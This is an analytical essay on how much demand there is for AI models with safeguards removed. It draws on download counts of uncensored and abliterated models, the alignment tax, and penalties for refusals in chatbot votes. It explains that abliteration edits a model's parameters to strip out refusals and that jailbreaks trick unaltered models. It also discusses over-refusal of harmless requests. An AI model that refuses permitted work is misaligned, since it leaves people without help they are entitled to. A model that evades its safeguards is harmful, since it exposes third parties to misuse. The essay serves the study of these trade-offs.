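# Measuring demand for AI models with fewer safeguards

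## What demand for fewer safeguards means and why its size matters

AI developers add safeguards to their models, which are measures meant to prevent harmful use. Some buyers dislike these safeguards and look for models with fewer of them. Others, often businesses, want a model that behaves predictably and that they can offer their own customers without worry. How much each group spends largely determines what a safeguard costs the developer.

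Most of these products are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and then write replies to a user's request, or prompt. ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

### Safeguards, and models without them

Users probably notice trained refusals more than any other safeguard. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all train their models to turn down requests the companies consider harmful, and large numbers of workers teach the models when and how to refuse, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. A refusal is ethical if it cites harm or rules, and technical if it cites inability ("I can't open that file").

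Other safeguards are outside the model. A filter is a separate program that scans prompts or replies and blocks some of them. An age check can limit sexual content, for example, to people who have shown that they are adults. A developer's contract may require that nobody use the model for mass surveillance, even if the model does nothing to enforce this.

Safeguards also cause over-refusal, which means refusing a request that is harmless or that the developer's own policy allows. For example, a crime novelist might ask how a poison works and get a warning instead of an answer.

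An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its replies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released such models. Running one at home avoids the filters and age checks on the developer's website, but the model still refuses some requests because its training built those refusals into the parameters. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses. An abliterated model is a type of uncensored model made by editing the parameters that produce refusals, without ordinary retraining. In May 2026, NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, up from about 600 in 2024.

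These alterations differ from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an unaltered model into complying. The developer can later block those prompts. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested unsafe requests on 20 modified models and on unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent, so the label "uncensored" is mostly accurate.

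### Terms for measuring demand

Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what their choices suggest they want. Someone who tells an interviewer that they like salad for lunch but buys chips four days out of five has stated one preference and revealed another. When asked about AI safeguards, people can understate some wants and overstate others. Few will tell an interviewer that they want a chatbot for pornography, and many will agree that AI should be safe but won't pay extra for it.

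Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give up, usually in money, to get or avoid a feature. A traveller who buys extra legroom at £15 but declines it at £20 has a willingness to pay between the two. When a feature isn't sold separately, researchers can run a choice experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in features and price. In a simpler test, people see two model replies and choose the one they prefer. The refusal penalty is the drop in a model's chance of its reply being chosen when it refuses.

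Churn is the share of customers who leave a service in a given period. For example, a gym with 200 members that loses 10 of them in March has a monthly churn of 5 percent. Multihoming means using several services at once, as many people do with taxi apps. It makes churn harder to interpret, because a user whose usual chatbot refuses a request can take that one request to another model and keep both subscriptions. The developer then loses some usage but sees no cancellation.

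### The alignment tax

In AI research, alignment roughly means getting an AI system to act as people intend. The alignment tax is the extra cost, or the lost performance and revenue, of making a system safe, compared with an unsafe one. Wiktionary traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano. He described a tension between making an AI competent and making it robustly try to do what its user wants, and defined the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

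Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made a narrower claim in 2017 about development time, without considering customers. Yudkowsky argued that a careful project to build a very advanced AI would take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner.

The Effective Altruism Forum's *alignment tax* entry summarises two ways Christiano saw to deal with the tax. Developers can come to accept it, through persuasion or agreements among themselves, or researchers can reduce it by making AI systems easier to align. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, and the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

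Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, applied the idea to companies competing for customers. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike distinguished between lost performance, development costs and delays before release. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three months for new models.

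For lost performance Leike proposed a unit that converts easily into money: the extra computing that the safer model needs, each time it runs, to match the unaligned one. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. (Leike also prices writing four answers on a tenth of tasks at 40 percent. Counted the same way, as extra computing, it comes to 30.)

Optimists argue that the tax can be tiny, or can turn into a gain. Their early evidence came from Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested models of different sizes with and without a 4,600-word prompt made of 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did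 noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of language prediction, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt.

About four months later, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried a more intensive method, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they like. Small models again did worse on a wide variety of tests. The two large models improved on tests that gave no worked examples and did about as well as before on tests that gave a few. Bai and colleagues call these gains "alignment bonuses".

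These test scores come from models now many generations old, and a better score does not necessarily lead to a sale. The 2021 prompt also contained no example of an assistant refusing anything, so the experiment measured how politeness and accuracy affected scores but almost entirely left out refusals. Askell and colleagues caution that stronger interventions could reduce performance. Bai and colleagues did train for harmlessness and found that it conflicted with helpfulness, although larger models for scoring answers handled both better.

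### Refusals are one part of alignment

Askell and colleagues define an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. Declining to help build a bomb falls under "harmless", but much of alignment has nothing to do with refusing. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still invent its sources, or it could give accurate answers, admit doubt and stay within its instructions without ever refusing.

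For example, a security tester hired by a bank to break into its systems wants a model that writes working attack code without objecting. But the tester also very much wants the model to attack only the machines the bank has agreed to, and to report truthfully what it did. This buyer would value a model more if it refused less but kept the rest of its alignment.

Early evidence from OpenAI's customers suggests that people do not want an unaligned model as such. A language model that has had only its initial training is hard to use because it has not been trained to help. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without this training. In one set of human ratings, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on average, even though GPT-3 was given worked examples. Leike adds that this comparison does not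 account for content restrictions, which may make a model less useful when it refuses legitimate requests. Training a model to be helpful therefore seems commercially worthwhile, and the doubt is about refusals and other restrictions.

Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 has separate alignment assessments for a variant with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov, its model for government customers. The parts of alignment are not fully independent. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three concepts of alignment and argues that a realistic measure can advance one while working against another.

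Removing refusals may also change other behaviour. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR about abliterated models with a "bubbly persona" that cheer on a user's plan to build a bomb. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from demonstrations, with no measured rate. But a buyer who only wanted the refusals removed might not want a model that also encourages whatever they propose.

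### From demand to adoption

Suppose several developers have roughly equal models and one adds a safeguard. If some customers would pay to avoid it, they have a reason to move to a rival. The lost revenue gives the developer a reason to weaken the safeguard and its rivals a reason not to copy it. If customers would instead pay to have the safeguard, the developer gains revenue from its rivals, the alignment tax is small or negative, and developers will adopt the safeguard without being forced to. How much revenue moves between developers depends on how many customers run into the safeguard, how many of those leave and what they would have paid.

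Leike thought the threshold might be low. Businesses that reach a model through an API, a connection between their software and the developer's, can easily switch suppliers, so even a 10 percent loss in performance could drive them away. Leike gave the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative restrictions that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted. Leike conceded that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

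Pessimists extend the argument from one product to the whole industry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety work as slowing development by taking up computing power and time, and claims that American and Chinese developers racing towards human-level AI are rationally keeping it to a minimum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reason for underinvestment in safety that applies even without a race, which is that many harms from AI fall on people who are neither the developer nor the customer. For example, when someone uses a model to make sexual images of a person without consent, no measure of willingness to pay will include the harm to the victim, because the victim is not buying anything.

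Drug companies race each other to market but rarely skimp on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who can reject a product, heavy liability, and patients and doctors who strongly prefer medicines with a proven record. AI lacked these pressures when the paper was published. Large buyers could supply some of the missing pressure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes strict standards of disclosure and outside checking for safety research, but acknowledges that a laboratory adopting them alone would be at a disadvantage. Once buyers require these standards, meeting them helps a laboratory win contracts.

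Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works the optimistic case out formally. One provider sells access to its model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers each agency's costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency pays for it in reputation or penalties. Tsoy writes an agency's cost per unit sold as

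c = a + b / N^β

Here N is the effective number of examples in the model's safety training, b is how sensitive costs are to safety, β is how easily the model learns from the examples, and a is the cost that would remain after perfect training. The provider can add examples that benefit every agency, and each agency can add examples that benefit only itself.

An agency with lower costs takes sales from its competitors, so competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider bears no accident costs directly and gains from safety only through the access fee it negotiates. That fee does not fully repay the provider for the gains, so it may invest too little. In this model, a legal minimum raises investment in safety, but a strict one cuts profits and might slow adoption or push the provider out of the market.

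Two of Tsoy's assumptions limit how far this result applies. First, the result covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Second, Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the chatbot less useful, and that more examples only bring it closer to the best balance between safety and usefulness. This rules out over-refusal, along with every customer who would pay to avoid a safeguard. The result is a fair guide to buyers who bear the losses from accidents themselves, but their share of the market has to be measured separately.

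Developers have their own expectations about how investors will see the cost of safeguards. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety.

### Four wants that look alike

People avoid safeguards for different reasons, and a developer would have to do different things to win them back.

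Some users want content that the rules forbid. NPR found several accounts on X whose owners said they made pornography with abliterated models. It also found a user on a cybercrime forum seeking help with scam calls, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Security researchers and police who simulate terrorist attacks also want forbidden content, but for lawful purposes. A developer can serve these people only by relaxing the rules, at least for customers it has vetted.

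Demand for relief from over-refusal is different because the developer never meant to turn these customers away. The novelist who asked about poison would be satisfied with a more accurate safeguard. If such customers leave, the lost revenue is a cost of the safeguard's inaccuracy, and counting it as a cost of safety overstates the alignment tax.

Some people also want privacy and control over their own model. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people ask it on their own computers. More than half of the altered models that Sokhansanj identified came in a file format suited to consumer hardware, which is consistent with wanting to run models at home as well as wanting to avoid refusals. Some people object to who makes the rules. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, complained to NPR that a very small set of entities decides what is acceptable.

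Paying customers of the big developers also care about control. Fortune (2026) reported that users objected in June 2026 to a silent downgrade in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that the company changed course. Anthropic had said the safeguards were meant to stop adversaries from using Claude for work such as optimising their own chips, and that most coding was unaffected. Users objected partly because the safeguard was hidden, and a developer can address that complaint by disclosing it. Mowshowitz also lists Fable's data-retention issues among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with unpopular models and a strong rival from OpenAI.

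The customers who want freedom from contractual limits on use are mostly large institutions. The US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the president then ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology, that Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk, and that a court fight was still going on in October. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Because the dispute was over permitted uses, a model that refused less often would not by itself have settled it.

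Unlike contract disputes, downloads leave no record of what the user wanted. One person may download an abliterated model to generate pornography, another to get the murder scene that a chatbot declined to write, and a third to keep medical questions on a laptop at home, but the download count rises by one in each case.

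## Counting downloads of models with safeguards removed

Download counts are probably the easiest evidence of demand for fewer safeguards to find, because they are public, and they cover millions of choices. Estimating how many people they represent is harder. Researchers have to decide which models to count, find them, remove copies and choose a comparison for the total. The main studies differ at almost every step, and their download totals differ by more than 100 million.

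### Deciding what to count, and finding it

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts only models deliberately altered to remove their refusals. The company searched Hugging Face for repositories (the folders in which users publish models) that appeared between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and also checked everything 15 prolific accounts had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30 percent as false matches. Of the remaining 12,360, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were repackaged copies, 547 were blends of several models and 178 were datasets for removing safeguards. No human checked GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown.

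*Uncensored AI in the Wild* also relied on search terms, but its list included "roleplay". Someone can build a role-play model for fantasy adventures without removing any refusals, so some of the 8,608 repositories it had found by September 2025 probably don't belong. Its test of unsafe requests, in which modified models complied about four times as often as unmodified ones, suggests that most do. But Sokhansanj picked the 20 modified models as large, recent representatives of their families, so the result may not hold for the models people download most. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39 percent of the requests without any help, which makes the line between altered and ordinary models less sharp than the averages suggest. (For the modified models' average, 10a Labs quotes 74.1 percent from an earlier preprint instead of the published 80.0.)

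*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the widest definition, counting any model that lacks proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had them. Many models on Hugging Face have incomplete descriptions, so a keyword search misses some that lack safeguards. Lin and colleagues instead mapped how 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets were derived from one another, and trained a classifier to judge each model partly by the models and datasets it was linked to. For example, a model with an uninformative description probably has few safeguards if its maker trained it on a dataset of toxic conversations. On models with known labels, the classifier was right 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.2 percent for a keyword search.

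The classifier identified 11,598 uncensored models in data up to July 2025. As a check, Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to 84 uncensored models and 22 censored ones. The uncensored models answered 69 percent without refusing, compared with 23 percent for the censored models. The classifier's known mistakes include labeling Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that Meta had trained for safety, as uncensored, apparently because its description warns about unpredictable output.

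### Removing copies

Most of these repositories are copies. Many models are too large for a home computer, so other users compress them and publish the results, often in several formats. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original, but the copies were very unevenly spread. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, more than nine each. Three accounts made 52 percent of all the copies.

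Compressed copies also make up about three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues identified. Without them, 2,951 models remain, which is fairly close to 10a Labs' 3,471 originals. The counts are close partly by luck, since the two studies used different definitions and ended eight months apart. Still, a count of 12,000 uncensored models corresponds to roughly 3,000 distinct ones, many of them variations on the same few families from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral.

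The published totals look contradictory until one lines up their dates and definitions.

| Source | Total | Data up to | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any, and compressed copies |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | 8,608 | September 2025 | Text models that match a list of search terms, and copies |
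| 10a Labs | 12,360 | March 2026 | Altered models, copies, blends and datasets |
| NPR | over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated |
| A later online catalogue | over 15,000 | 2026 | Abliterated models in a loose sense, and every compressed copy |

NPR's figure is more recent than 10a Labs' but smaller, because abliteration is only one way to uncensor a model. The later catalogue also describes its models as abliterated, but it includes some that people altered by ordinary retraining or only repackaged. The date of a count also matters, because uploads reached about 900 to 1,100 a month in early 2026. Another three months at that pace would have taken 10a Labs' total past 15,000 under its own definition.

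Deletions lower the count. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account with 936 of the copies disappeared from Hugging Face. That alone would have made a recount almost 8 percent lower, even though other accounts still offered copies of many uncensored models.

### What Hugging Face counts as a download

Hugging Face measures downloads by counting file requests, not people. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that each repository has certain tracked files, usually a small settings file, and that every request for one of them adds a download. A request counts even if it retrieves only the file's details and not the file itself. A program that downloads a model once and then checks for updates every morning could therefore add 365 downloads in a year.

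Compressed models often come in GGUF, a format suited to home computers, and Hugging Face counts a download for each GGUF file. Most people download one file, but someone who copies a whole repository with eight compression levels adds eight downloads.

Hugging Face also counts repeated requests from the same person. For datasets, its *Datasets Download Stats* treats all requests from one internet address within five minutes as a single download. The rules for models mention nothing similar, and Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that its download figures include repeats by the same user. Hugging Face sells logs that can distinguish users, but only to organisations and only for models they publish themselves, so an outside researcher can't get them for somebody else's abliterated model.

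Download counts don't measure how much people use a model. A hobbyist who downloads an uncensored model once and talks to it every evening for a year adds one download. A programmer testing an app on a cloud machine that starts empty each time could add 200 in a week, because the app has to download the model again for every test, and may never read a reply.

Download counts miss some use. If a company downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers, Hugging Face counts one download. Sokhansanj thought this was rare for uncensored models, having found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, in October 2025. Downloads also go uncounted when a program fetches the model itself but skips the file that Hugging Face tracks, according to a forum answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*.

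Even the all-time totals can fall. In June 2026, a user recorded a drop from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days for Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model from Alibaba. The total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell 10 percent over the same days. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), Hugging Face's staff called this a known issue that they were working on.

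yjernite, in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, gives researchers Hugging Face's own view that no single true count exists, because the answer depends on choices such as how to treat spam and stored copies. Hugging Face's *HF Data for Research* recommends the counts for trends and relative comparisons, and calls them less reliable for absolute comparisons. The ratio of one model's downloads to another's is therefore worth more than either number alone, provided that the same distortions affect both.

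### Why the average download count misleads

Lin and colleagues report a mean of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but a few very popular models raise this figure, so it overstates how popular a typical one is. Across 11,598 models, the mean amounts to about 179 million downloads, and the ten most popular models account for 85 million of these. Even the tenth has 2.56 million, about 165 times the mean.

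The rest of the list is much less popular. Twenty-five models have more than a million downloads each and at least 100 million between them, which leaves an average below 7,000 for the other 11,573. Only 7.9 percent of the models passed 10,000 downloads, so the median is below 10,000. Given how the counter works, a few automated systems could produce a count that size.

Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are unmodified Mistral, GPT-Neo and GPT-J models. Lin and colleagues include them because they lack safeguards, but nobody had removed any. Mistral-7B-v0.1 comes first, with almost 20 million downloads. Most people who downloaded it probably wanted a good small model to build on and may not have thought about its lack of refusals. The seven models account for about 73 million downloads, or 40 percent of the total, but those downloads are almost no evidence of demand for removing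 safeguards.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 43.1 million downloads, a quarter of the total implied by Lin and colleagues, even though it collected its data two months later. Its narrower definition probably explains most of the gap. Download figures were unavailable for 837 of its repositories, but those repositories would need to be very popular to close the gap.

The same paper's abstract mistakenly attributes just over 60 percent of downloads to the top 5 percent of providers. According to the body of the paper, the top *five accounts* had 60.6 percent. The top 20 accounts had 85.8 percent, so the top 5 percent, about 65 accounts, must have had at least that much.

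Such concentration is normal on Hugging Face. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* finds that 50 companies, groups and individuals receive about 80 percent of all downloads on the site. But it also means that a quirk in how programs fetch files from one or two big accounts can change the total for uncensored models by millions of downloads.

It is also unclear how many of the 43.1 million downloads were of compressed copies. Sokhansanj puts compressed models at 10.1 percent of tracked downloads, with 2.76 million for the GGUF format. But Sokhansanj also attributes 9.2 million downloads to one account, mradermacher, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of compressed copies. These figures are hard to reconcile, and until someone does, it would be unwise to conclude that people mostly ignore the compressed copies.

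### Comparing with ordinary models

All the uncensored models in the study together had 43.1 million downloads, only slightly more than one popular small model from Alibaba. That model, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million on the same date. The uncensored models made up about 0.4 percent of the more than two million models on the site.

A fairer comparison is between an abliterated model and its original, because the two have nearly the same abilities and run on the same hardware. The best public figures for this are from Ollama, a program for running models at home that counts each download from its online library as a "pull". In spring 2026, Ollama listed 85 million pulls for DeepSeek-R1, a popular Chinese reasoning model, and 672,800 for an abliterated version, according to the publisher's Ollama page. That is 0.8 percent of the original's total.

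Other pairs give similar results. The same account's abliterated Qwen3 had 175,300 pulls, or 0.6 percent of the original's 28.5 million. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the abliterated version had 5,589 pulls, or 0.5 percent of the original's 1.1 million.

These are lifetime totals, so the periods match only roughly. An abliterated version can appear only after its original, so it has less time to collect pulls. It is also harder to find, because the original is in Ollama's main library and the altered version is in one user's account. Other people publish uncensored versions of the same model, and this comparison leaves out their pulls. Some users may also avoid altered models because removing refusals can make them less capable. All of these factors lower the ratio. Even if interest were three times what the ratio suggests, uncensored versions would account for only 2 or 3 percent of pulls.

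Older models in the main library seem to show far more demand. Llama 2 Uncensored had 2.6 million pulls in about May 2026, 38 percent as many as the 6.8 million for Meta's original Llama 2. The uncensored model had 168,000 pulls in spring 2024, according to Ollama's *llama2 uncensored*, and 1.4 million in about January 2026. It then gained 1.2 million in about four months, which is strange because nobody had updated it for two years and much better models were available for free. In *Uncensored*, rxcs's list of favourites shows just 515 recent downloads of the same model on Hugging Face.

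Download counts for several other old models grew just as oddly. MegaDolphin, an unwieldy model with 120 billion parameters, went from 58,600 pulls in about December 2025 to 538,700 in May. Over the same months, pulls of Dolphin 3, the most popular model in the Dolphin family, rose only from 3.5 million to 3.8 million.

Automated fetching is the most likely explanation. In the May figures, a model for writing database queries, one for checking facts and one for extracting text each have 17 versions in the library and between 496,000 and 502,000 pulls. Many lesser-known models with 33 versions have between 850,000 and 960,000 pulls. Real users would be unlikely to download different models so evenly, but a program that fetched every version of every model would produce this pattern. Other software libraries also get automated downloads. npm's *numeric precision matters* mentions robots that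 download every package in its registry of JavaScript code for analysis.

Automated pulls should distort the DeepSeek comparison less, because a million of them would hardly change a total of 85 million. Bots also seem to skip models in users' own accounts. The abliterated Phi-4-mini, which is in a user's account, has five versions and only 5,589 pulls, while Marco-o1, an obscure model in the main library with the same number of versions, has 202,400. A share of around 1 percent is therefore a much better guess than 38 percent, at least for recent models.

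### Testing supply against demand

More uncensored models could mean that more people want them, or only that they have become easier to make. A free tool released in November 2025 helps to separate the two explanations, because it automated work that had taken some technical knowledge. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had ever produced one grew from about 640 to more than 1,055.

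People used the tool for 132 originals in November 2025, its first month, or 55.5 percent of the total, and its share was 54 percent in early 2026. If that share held throughout, about 155 originals a month came from other methods, still well above 89. Some of that may be due to missing labels, because a fifth of all originals carry no information about how their makers altered them.

If a shortage of models had been holding back use, applications should have multiplied after the tool came out in November. To check this, 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, but the acceleration began in mid-2025, months before the tool. Sokhansanj's data suggest that growth in uncensored models was slowing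 in mid-2025, perhaps because developers were releasing fewer notable new models to alter.

10a Labs credits easier distribution. By mid-2025 Ollama's library had matured, and a programmer could add a model from it to an application with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43 percent of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14 percent. Thirty percent of the applications use models from the Dolphin family, which is in Ollama's library by default.

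This is good evidence that the increase in new models did not lead people to build the applications, but it doesn't show that people's desire for uncensored models grew. Easier distribution could have increased use without any change in desire. 10a Labs also gives no count of applications built on ordinary models. If those also grew about fivefold over the same period, which seems plausible given how fast AI programming spread, then applications built on uncensored models grew no faster than the others.

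Public requests are a more direct sign of demand. The mradermacher account lets people request compressed versions of particular models, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Someone who writes a request and waits for the result probably plans to run the model. Four fifths of the models the account produces are uncensored, but 10a Labs doesn't report what share of the requests are for uncensored models.

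### Curiosity, research or regular use

One interpretation is that most downloads come from people who are experimenting. Three fifths of producers published only one uncensored model. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks), an average of about seven each, and more than a third of the stars belong to 109 applications built on one producer's models. Researchers also add to the download counts. Sokhansanj downloaded 25 models to test, and Lin and colleagues tested 106.

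Criminal demand looks small on the three underground forums that Lin and colleagues searched. Of the 16,106 listings they examined, 32 involved uncensored models. Most of these advertised applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build one.

Some people clearly use models with safeguards removed regularly, and some pay for them. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that ran on uncensored open-weight models, 37 of which offered sexual role-play. One of them, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users, and 183 accounts on its discussion server mentioned buying a membership. The number of subscribers is presumably higher, since most customers don't announce their purchases. Another company, Venice.ai, commissioned its own uncensored model and charges for access to it.

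The applications on GitHub suggest quite different uses. General chatbots make up 37 percent, cybersecurity tools 16 percent and document-processing programs another 16 percent. Only 92 of the 1,643 applications, or about 6 percent, are for sexual role-play or stories. The two samples probably reflect different people. The GitHub sample contains what programmers are willing to publish under their account names, whereas members of the public can visit the websites in private. A researcher who looked only at GitHub would badly underestimate demand for sexual content.

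Estimates of how much of the use is harmful depend heavily on who classifies it. 10a Labs labelled 411 applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 1,045 GitHub repositories, of which 229 used uncensored models. They judged that most of these had benign purposes and that 14, or 6 percent, offered malicious services, all of them sexual role-play or storytelling. The 10a Labs sample is later and larger, and may really contain a higher share of malicious applications, but it was classified by a single AI model with no human check. The 25 percent is also a share of applications, and nobody knows how many people run each one.

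On balance, models with safeguards removed do have regular users, but far fewer than the download totals suggest. These users may also still use the big developers' models. Of the 52 websites, 71 percent also offered models with safeguards, including closed ones such as GPT-4o, so many of their customers can switch between the two kinds under one subscription.

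## Measuring how much a refusal puts users off

Downloads provide some evidence about people who went looking for a model with fewer safeguards, but most users never look for one. Researchers can estimate how much refusals bother a broader group by using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for one reply or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so brand loyalty can't influence it.

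### Calculating the penalty

Voters on the site choose between replies, so a researcher has to pick out the refusals and compare how often they win with how often other replies win. This comparison can mislead because refusals are usually short and voters tend to favour long replies. A weak model would also lose many votes whether or not it refused. A regression deals with both problems by estimating how much a refusal changes the chance of winning when the model, its opponent and the length of both replies stay the same.

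Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, applied this method to 49,938 pairs of replies. The models all predate 2025, so the results are out of date for particular products. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted the full set. The classifier was right on 88 percent of the labelled replies held back from its training. It identifies ethical refusals, technical refusals and disclaimers, in which the model states a reservation but still attempts the task.

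| Type of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Change in chance of winning, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.16% | 36% | 33% | 31% | baseline |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.24% | 38% | 34% | 28% | −7.3 points |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.74% | 30% | 39% | 31% | −9.8 points |
| Technical refusal | 3.21% | 16% | 46% | 39% | −21.4 points |
| Ethical refusal | 2.66% | 8% | 51% | 41% | −37.5 points |

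Ethical refusals won 8 percent of their votes, half the rate of technical refusals and less than a quarter of the rate of normal replies. With the controls, the penalty for an ethical refusal is 37.5 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of 28. The raw gap is smaller probably mainly because both models receive the same prompt, so a refusal is often compared with another refusal, which is easier to beat than a normal reply. Against normal replies, ethical refusals won only 4 percent of the time. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because both replies respond to the same request.

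The 37.5-point drop shouldn't be taken too literally, because a normal reply wins only 36 percent of the time and a win rate can't fall below zero. The regression fits straight lines, so it can overshoot in extreme cases like this one. It is safer to conclude that an ethical refusal almost never beats a real answer.

A technical refusal gives the user no more help, yet its penalty is 16 points smaller. Pasch suggests that people accept a limit on what a model can do more easily than a judgement on what they asked for. But the prompts also differ. Someone who asks for today's gold price may already suspect the model can't look it up.

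Voters were slightly more accepting of refusals when the prompt was plainly sensitive. Pasch ran the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. Refusals won 11 percent of votes on the 796 flagged prompts and 7 percent on the 1,859 unflagged ones. They won 15 percent on prompts about illegal activity but only 5 percent on sexual or violent prompts. Pasch reports identical win, loss and tie rates for the sexual and violent categories, which may be a copying error. Even on flagged prompts, refusals won less than half as often as normal replies usually do.

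### Frequency times severity

A severe penalty costs a developer little if it rarely applies. Multiplying the two numbers gives a rough estimate of the total:

2.66% of replies × 37.5 points per refusal ≈ 1.0 point

If a model that refused at the average rate had stopped refusing entirely while its rivals kept refusing, it would have won about one more vote in every hundred. Using the raw gap of 28 points instead gives a gain of 0.7 votes per hundred. The estimate applies only when one developer makes the change alone, because one model's win is another's loss. If every developer stopped refusing at once, the average win rate could rise only to the extent that ties became wins.

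About 70 percent of the ethical refusals answered prompts that the moderation filter had not flagged. Pasch describes many of these prompts as light-hearted or ambiguous, such as jokes and questions about cheating in video games. About 0.7 of the one-point loss therefore comes from refusing requests that look harmless, and a developer could recover most of that by calibrating its safeguards better, without weakening them. The other 0.3 of a point is closer to a loss that safety makes unavoidable.

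This split depends on the filter's accuracy. A carefully worded request for something dangerous can pass unflagged, so some of the 1,859 refusals were probably correct. The filter also flags legal violent and sexual material that some developers would allow. These two errors skew the split in opposite directions, and it is hard to tell which is larger. I would guess calibration still accounts for more than half of the gain.

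An average loss of one point can also include much larger losses among a few users. At 2.66 percent, about one reply in 38 is a refusal. If refusals were spread evenly, most people would get one occasionally and not mind, but if they fall mainly on crime writers, nurses and security testers, those users get them constantly and have much more reason to leave than the average suggests. We can't tell from the votes how often each user was refused.

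### Softer ways to refuse

Developers can also make a refusal less severe by wording it differently. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 480 people in the United States, who gave 3,840 ratings in total. Each participant asked four chatbots prepared questions that sounded neutral, such as how to make a fire without matches. Each question came with an innocent or malicious purpose for the participant to imagine. For the fire question, the purpose was either preparing for a camping trip or being able to destroy evidence.

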